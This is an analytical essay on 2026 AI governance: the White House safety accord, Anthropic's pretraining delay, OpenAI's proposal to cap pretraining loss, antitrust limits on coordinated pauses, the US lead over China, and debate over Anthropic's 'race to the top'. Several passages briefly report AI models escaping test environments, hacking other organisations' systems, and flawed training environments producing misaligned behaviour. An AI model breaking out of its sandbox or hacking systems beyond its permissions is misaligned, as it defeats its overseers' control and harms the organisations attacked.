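Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Nvidia designs the chips on which most labs train their models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

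- Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

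The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The agreement created no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Every signatory promised to have an outside evaluator, so none is at a disadvantage for having one. But a company could keep this promise by hiring an auditor for a few weeks each year, which is much less than Amodei had proposed. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks,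 by then speaking as Trump's AI adviser, treated it as already a success.

Anthropic's influence on the accord is hard to isolate. Amodei had called for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and his November essay describes the accord as advocating similar steps. But by then three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, and the accord's promise about unintended hacking clearly refers to such incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow development. The government also had its own reasons to want a signed document before the elections.

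### A training run postponed to January

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November that set out five principles for a federal law. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people in control, and to pace frontier development more generally. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and did not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both conditions.

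In the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, which Anthropic had decided it needed to do first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay.

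That makes it different from the summer's pauses, which followed break-ins. Anthropic also announced this delay while it was still under way, so for once rivals could take it into account. Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) made it hard for competitors to miss.

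Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. But Anthropic could lose much less ground than that. Staff can improve their training methods while they wait, and the idle computers can do other work, so the eventual model may arrive less than six weeks late or be better than it would have been. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That would set its capabilities work back further and make the delay harder to dismiss as a scheduling decision.

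### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

OpenAI proposed a different way to slow down. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that labs use this measure to set common limits. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a specified milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as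 if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured 13 models on a private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. By the formula above, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

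The disclosure had a drawback for OpenAI because it showed competitors where the company stood. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern, linking there to Amodei's September essay. Altman called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on common limits. He noted that the labs had already promised in the White House accord to set standards together, and he thought a discussion of perplexity could help them do so.

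Anthropic's answer came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and wrote that he was "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Labs seldom admit so directly that they are following a rival. Outsiders had been pressing Anthropic to do it, among them Ajeya Cotra of METR and, four days earlier, Mowshowitz. Kaplan did not accept loss as a sufficient basis for a limit, however, and he used these figures to explain why:

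| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed never to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was considerably more capable. Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

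Kaplan's other objections concern how labs would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he argued that a lab could adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as good, at almost no cost. He also argued that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he cited flawed ones that the company had already partly blamed for recent incidents. That part of his argument deserves some weight because it draws on his own company's failures. Alongside loss, he would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

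In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) raises the further problem that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train. Labs could use Anthropic's six-week delay in the same way.

Pachocki had conceded much of this himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four difficulties he named: labs' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that a lab could cheat. It could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would stay within a limit on loss because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still conclude that a limit would be good, though less good than other pacing proposals, and could form part of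 a better scheme.

### What each proposal can verify, and whom it favours

Each lab calculates its loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Outsiders can compare how steeply two labs' curves fall, but not whether one lab's loss of 0.88 is better than another's. They also cannot verify the figures themselves. An embedded evaluator could rerun the test on the lab's models, including unreleased ones, and confirm the result without publishing the code. The two companies' proposals therefore fit together better than their public exchange suggests, since OpenAI had mostly addressed what to measure and Anthropic had mostly addressed who should check it.

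The difficulty of comparing labs affects who would gain from a limit. A shared ceiling at the leader's present level would make the leader wait while the others caught up, but labs can't set one if their figures aren't comparable. It would be simpler for each lab to promise not to go below its own current loss, which would preserve the leader's lead. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and that an unreleased internal model is further ahead still. If OpenAI could count that model as its starting point, such a freeze might suit it well, though it has not said that it wants one on these terms.

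A limit on loss alone would also help labs whose strength is reinforcement learning, since that work could continue. Limiting measured ability instead raises another question of fairness, because the score in Kaplan's table is Anthropic's own. Rivals would be unlikely to accept a limit that one competitor measured for all of them.

Compulsory embedded evaluators would favour Anthropic in a more ordinary way, because it has already accepted the expense and awkwardness of hosting them. A law would mainly burden labs that had not. Large companies could also afford evaluators more easily than small ones. Each company had proposed the rule it was best prepared to follow, though this does not make either proposal insincere.

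### Whether antitrust law allows it

American labs that agree to slow down may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Lawfare warns that a pause could look like one of these, because the labs would be agreeing when to bring products to market. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Including those details would make a pause more likely to hold but also make it look more like a cartel.

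On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an unlawful agreement. Rivals do not break the law merely by behaving alike, so the subscribers would have to show that the four leaders had made an agreement and not just expressed their opinions separately.

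Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different things. A lab can let in evaluators, publish its loss or postpone its own training without asking anyone, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. But it risks violating antitrust law if it promises a competitor to hold back a model in return for the same promise. Each lab can lawfully put pressure on the others by example, but an explicit agreement, which would work more reliably, carries more legal risk.

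*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses cooperation through joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, and argues that fear of antitrust action may deter labs even when cooperation would clearly do good. Another Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could also create safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

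Guidance on safety research would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down. Pachocki's proposal might avoid the problem because, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the limits individually. But if the labs first met to settle the number, a court might still find that they had made an agreement.

### The American lead over China

Chinese labs have not joined any of these efforts. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian states allows, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. In November he estimated that American models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

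More precisely, his limit on the total delay is the lead that the labs start with, whatever speed they choose. Suppose that American labs are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese labs continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. In that time the American labs make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they slow down by only a quarter, the lead lasts 36 months and they make 27 months' worth of progress, which again gains them nine months.

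Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but by his own estimate the lead over China would provide a year at most. The remaining time would have to come from a longer lead or from Chinese cooperation. He supports tighter export controls on chips to extend the lead and talks with China about safety to secure its cooperation, and he welcomed an agreement that autumn on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The two aims may conflict, since a government facing tighter controls has less reason to trust the country imposing them.

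The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models and research, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Sacks and other critics think any slowdown would help an adversary with no such scruples. Their objection is strong against a delay of several years but weaker against one of six weeks, which would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

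### Coordinated pausing and mutual tests

Three years earlier, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper for GovAI, had proposed a way for labs to slow down together. Labs would test their models for dangerous abilities, and any lab whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work as well. All the labs would study the danger, put safeguards in place and resume only once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

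The paper describes four ways to organise a joint pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or be required by law to pause. The training pauses of 2026 were closest to the voluntary version, but the labs left out its central step. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic told the public only after most of the paused work had resumed. OpenAI paused again in September without any arrangement for the others to pause too.

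Alaga and Schuett already saw antitrust law as a major obstacle, particularly to a direct agreement. A shared auditor might be easier to defend. METR, which investigated OpenAI's break-in and placed staff inside Anthropic, has come closest to that role. In principle, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping to a slower pace without passing on secrets. But antitrust law also covers agreements that competitors reach through an intermediary, so an auditor that told them all when to stop would need legal protection too.

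The labs have had more success testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one set of tests that checked for invented facts, while its own reasoning models refused far less often and made more mistakes.

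Competitors make good testers because they have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults. They are less likely to exaggerate those faults when the company they are testing is about to publish a report on their own models in return. Such tests should also worry antitrust lawyers less than a pause would, because they don't restrict anyone's output. But the 2025 exercise covered models already on sale, and Apollo argues that the worst risks may arise much earlier.

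In September 2026 The Information reported that the two companies were close to a further deal to stress-test each other's AI. If the deal covered unreleased models, each lab would learn something about how far the other had got, which it needs to know before it can safely slow down. Each would also reveal some of its most valuable commercial information to its closest rival.

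## Whether a safety-minded lab should stay at the front

In the same autumn that Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic was selling some of the strongest models in the world and preparing to train stronger ones. He thinks the two are compatible. According to his "race to the top" theory, a careful company can make the whole industry safer, and can do this best from the front.

In his November essay, Amodei describes three ways this could happen. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Good practices attract researchers, which pushes other employers to match them. And detailed public accounts of the risks help society to supervise AI companies. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His argument can be set out in three premises:

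1. Rivals adopt safety practices from a company that researchers, customers and officials admire.
2. They adopt more of these practices, or adopt them sooner, if that company is at the frontier.
3. The risk this removes at the rivals is greater than the risk that comes from the speed one more strong competitor adds.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic's place at the front is therefore justified only if the extra influence it has there, compared with a close second place, is worth the extra acceleration.

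### How far admiration carries a practice

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) rejects the strategy but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. OpenAI's footnote about Anthropic's safety reports supports this. But rivals have mostly copied practices that required little sacrifice. No other lab matched the strict biology safeguards on Fable 5, and none joined Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms.

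Prominent figures in AI safety who had long been Anthropic's allies also broke with it in the months before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a joint declaration called the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

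Researchers who agree with Adler are unlikely to tell other employers to imitate Anthropic. That weakens one of the pressures Amodei relies on, but probably not by much yet, because rival managers care most about the people they are trying to hire, and Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees. The critics may also push every lab towards higher standards without presenting any company as a model.

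Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, thinks the company's approach may have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). This seems too strong for written policies and technical methods, which a lab can copy from a competitor it dislikes. OpenAI adopted ideas from Anthropic's policy after years of bad feeling between the two companies. Zarkesh's point is much stronger for an agreement to slow down, because each lab has to believe its rival is slowing down too.

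### Whether first place adds influence

The main evidence that a lab's influence grows with its rank is Amodei's experience. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, and that he has learned this repeatedly. He may well have, but he gives no example of a rival that ignored a practice while Anthropic was behind and adopted it once Anthropic was ahead.

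Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its most widely imitated practice, in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. Earlier that year, a participant in an online discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, because that would speed up the race. In 2026, Anthropic had some of the best models in the industry, but no rival adopted its most expensive safeguards.

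That comparison is not quite fair to Amodei. Writing a policy is far easier than blocking a whole field of science, and governments were asking for policies in 2023. Three rival chief executives endorsed his call for pacing within nine hours in September 2026, which a company two years behind could hardly have expected. But a company in second place may be only weeks behind. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's decision depended on whose models were better.

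Anthropic has sometimes spoken as if second place were useless. One of Calvin's criticisms is that it said, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed in October that Anthropic could have handled this better, and his November footnote contradicts the remark. Mowshowitz uses the footnote against him, pointing out that a lab can run the race to the top from second or joint first place.

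The better argument for leading is financial. CA23 describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy, and a lab with large revenues can also afford safeguards that annoy some customers. It is less clear how much of that revenue depends on being first rather than just good enough.

### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about September 2026. He trained models to operate computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. His argument in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) depends on Anthropic selecting for altruistic people and Amodei caring deeply about the world, both of which he believes. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

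If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. A safety rule that might make Anthropic fall behind then looks like a danger to everyone, so its supporters need an exceptionally strong case for it. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong that case seemed to have to be, and he thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then tried to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites its decision to keep a no-data-retention option for business customers, which it had planned to drop, and its 2026 withdrawal of its promise to stop.

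Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. If it judged OpenAI more generously, it would find its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh considers OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss an act of good faith, because OpenAI disclosed closely guarded figures with no assurance that anyone would do the same. He accepts that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from a limit based on loss. According to 凤凰网, he complained that Amodei's essay gave this disclosure only one sentence.

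Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. In Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Thompson, an outside technology analyst, argues that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

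All this explains how well-meaning people could go wrong, but it does not show that they have. A company can have a motive for distrusting a rival and still be right to distrust it. OpenAI's rushed tests and escaped models gave Anthropic reason to doubt it. But Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems too, so its record gives only limited support to the idea that it alone is fit to lead.

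Anthropic's behaviour provided some evidence about Zarkesh's theory. On 4 December, three days after he last updated the letter, Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure with its own loss curve, so it had evidently not dismissed the disclosure as a tactic. But Zarkesh had also predicted that there would be reasonable objections to any measure, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its commercial interests. Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss were good, so they don't show whether commercial interests influenced Anthropic. Its response to a limit that outside evaluators judged sound, but that left it behind a rival, would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic accepted such a limit, Zarkesh would have much less to worry about.

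Zarkesh's letter also partly supports the race to the top. He writes that Anthropic's competitors have come to share many of its concerns, as Amodei's theory predicts. But if rivals have become more responsible, there is less reason to fear one of them leading. That weakens the argument that Anthropic must win, though it does not weaken the argument that Anthropic can still teach its rivals something. Zarkesh does not want the company to disappear. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to do good if it gives up its pessimism about everyone else.

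### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Anthropic drafted a federal AI safety bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. The draft leaked to the press in October 2026, which started the most detailed public argument about Anthropic's conduct. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said federal law should override state law on AI safety only if the federal standard was very strong, and he promised to revise the draft.

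The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, if an independent evaluator supported the request. Cimino thought this power was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that officials must be able to stop such a model before arguing the case, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He suspected that Anthropic was putting its business first.

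Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode, wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, as Constantin reports. Amodei answered his nine criticisms two days later:

| What Calvin criticised | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; $500 billion in computing deals; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research; Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that began before the call for pacing |
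| The 2026 policy revision; the separate compliance framework | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back; the "second place" remark; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei added nine decisions that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost. They included the biology safeguards, the dispute with the Pentagon and the delay to Mythos, which he thought had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic had also backed California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had supported export controls on chips, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, published long risk reports and made a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit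 fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these costs are real, but they don't measure Anthropic's influence. Amodei's theory requires rivals to change, and most of his list concerns what Anthropic gave up. SB 53 is the clearest exception, because it put legal duties on every large developer in its scope, including those with no interest in imitating Anthropic. The biology safeguards are closer to a counterexample to his theory, because Amodei himself says rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

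His first answer in the table also does not address speed. Buying computers and using Claude to accelerate research may be ordinary for a frontier lab, but they also make the race faster. Anyone who accepts that Anthropic behaves like a normal competitor has therefore conceded much of the objection to its competing.

Political influence can lower a standard as well as raise it. According to Calvin, the draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei's November principles left more to the states, so critics probably helped change Anthropic's position, much as Anthropic hopes to change its rivals' positions.

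In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) makes a more general complaint about Anthropic's conduct. He is not sure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances", which for a lab that says it can't stop the race would mean working as hard to stop it as to win it.

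He also thinks Anthropic's leaders are evasive. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Such evasion is particularly damaging to the race to the top, because frank public discussion of risk is one of the three ways it is supposed to work. Eleven days after Soares's article, Amodei published his principles for a federal law and announced the six-week training delay. Both partly meet the duty Soares described, though neither answers Cooper's question.

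### Whether the standard is high enough

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to the top, but says it also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate", so rivals could copy it and still leave everyone in danger. He therefore thinks the first race does not make up for the second.

His verdict depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it mainly requires excellent day-to-day operation and people who care about the outcome, he thinks Anthropic could succeed after fixing some of its failings. If the problem is much harder than that, he considers the outlook grim whichever lab leads. Amodei must believe something like the more hopeful version, since he says the right choices can make the risks very small. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

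*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 essay, recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic about whether making superintelligence safe will require a pause of ten years or more. The two agreed that a 15 per cent chance would be a crux, meaning that their wider disagreement depended on it. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5 per cent. The essay concedes that at 5 per cent it would be unclear how to compare the risk of extinction with that of catastrophic misuse, but voices a suspicion that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for choosing a low figure. No experiment can yet settle how likely such a pause is to be needed, so people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether it should stay at the front.

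Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policies have focused on future catastrophes since the first version. She says they have neglected harm from the technology people already use, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's may have copied the omission.

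CA23 doubts that influence is Anthropic's main aim. The essay infers from the company's behaviour that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. The company would then continue to superintelligence and attempt a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention meant to make the world safe. Amodei rejects this description of the race to the top. If the description is accurate, the size of the lead is crucial. CA23 expects it to be less than a month, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment research.

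CA23 also offers one of the better defences of Anthropic that do not rest on its influence on rivals or policy. It argues that few other groups have a complete plan for making the world safe from AI, and that Anthropic's might be the best if the risk of misalignment is negligible. It also describes Anthropic's models as obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's, but the two companies' tests of each other's models in 2025 did not show such a clear difference.

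### How much a strong competitor speeds up the race

Zarkesh believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race in three ways. It has itself improved on the best available models. It has helped Chinese labs, which can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. And it has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement.

The usual defence of staying at the front is that rivals would have made the same progress anyway. In 2024, Anthropic presented Claude 3 as the best model available. In a forum discussion, *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one participant argued that slightly better scores a year after GPT-4 were "hardly a major accelerant". Another replied that perception could matter more than the scores. The reply has some merit, since a rival's managers and investors react to the claim that their company has fallen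 behind, even if the difference is small.

The launch of ChatGPT is the best-documented example of Anthropic speeding up a rival. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI hurried because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot, even though Anthropic was not leading at the time and had not released anything. A lab that stayed in second place would therefore still speed up its rivals, though by less.

The evidence from 2026 is ambiguous. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos so closely that OpenAI must already have developed most of the model's hacking abilities, and the frontier would have reached about the same level that spring without Mythos. But nobody knows how hard OpenAI would have been working by then if its closest competitor had been a year behind. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Distillation might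 have contributed, or Chinese researchers might have reached that level independently.

### A calculation with two unknowns

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 per cent if a safety-minded lab stayed out of the race. Suppose also that each month of research before the most dangerous models arrive is worth half a percentage point. By joining the race at the front, the lab removes a share, *r*, of the risk at its rivals, but the race speeds up and everyone loses *t* months. The benefit in percentage points is then

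20*r* − 0.5*t*.

| Risk removed at rivals (*r*) | 2 months lost | 6 months lost | 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| 15% | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| 30% | +5 | +3 | 0 |

A positive number means that the lab makes the world safer by leading. Two people could agree that the lab improves its rivals by 15 per cent and still reach opposite conclusions, if one thinks its leading loses two months and the other thinks it loses a year.

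The share of risk removed, *r*, also depends on how much of the lab's practice its rivals adopt and how much that practice reduces risk. If adopting all of the lab's practices would remove 30 per cent of the risk and rivals adopt half of them, *r* is 15 per cent. If adopting them all would remove only 10 per cent, adopting half brings *r* down to 5 per cent. Mowshowitz's objection can therefore succeed even if Amodei is right about imitation.

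The same formula can compare first place with second. Suppose that from second place the lab would remove 10 per cent of the risk, with a loss of two months, for a benefit of 1 point. From the front it would remove 15 per cent, but six months would be lost and the benefit would be zero. The world would then be better off if the lab came second, even though it would have 50 per cent more influence at the front. If only three months were lost by leading, the benefit would be 1.5 points and the lab should lead.

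These calculations leave out the danger from the lab's own models, which Adler's colleagues fear most. A 2 per cent chance that the lab itself causes the catastrophe would cancel the benefit of removing 15 per cent of the risk while losing two months.

Policy documents and contracts can show which practices rivals adopted, but not how much safer those practices made them. Better evidence would come from comparing rivals' model test results and serious incident counts before and after they adopted one of Anthropic's practices, and comparing the change with that at a lab that did not adopt it. To measure the time lost, the most useful records would be OpenAI's and Google's internal schedules from just before and just after Anthropic's major releases. An embedded evaluator could read the safety records and the schedules without publishing them, though so far only Anthropic has given METR that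 kind of lasting access.

The value of a month matters as much as either unknown, and Amodei thinks it has risen sharply since 2023. If a month were worth a full point instead of half, removing 15 per cent of the risk but losing six months would leave the world 3 points worse off instead of breaking even. By his account, leading is therefore harder to justify in 2026 than in 2023, unless Anthropic's influence on its rivals has grown just as fast.
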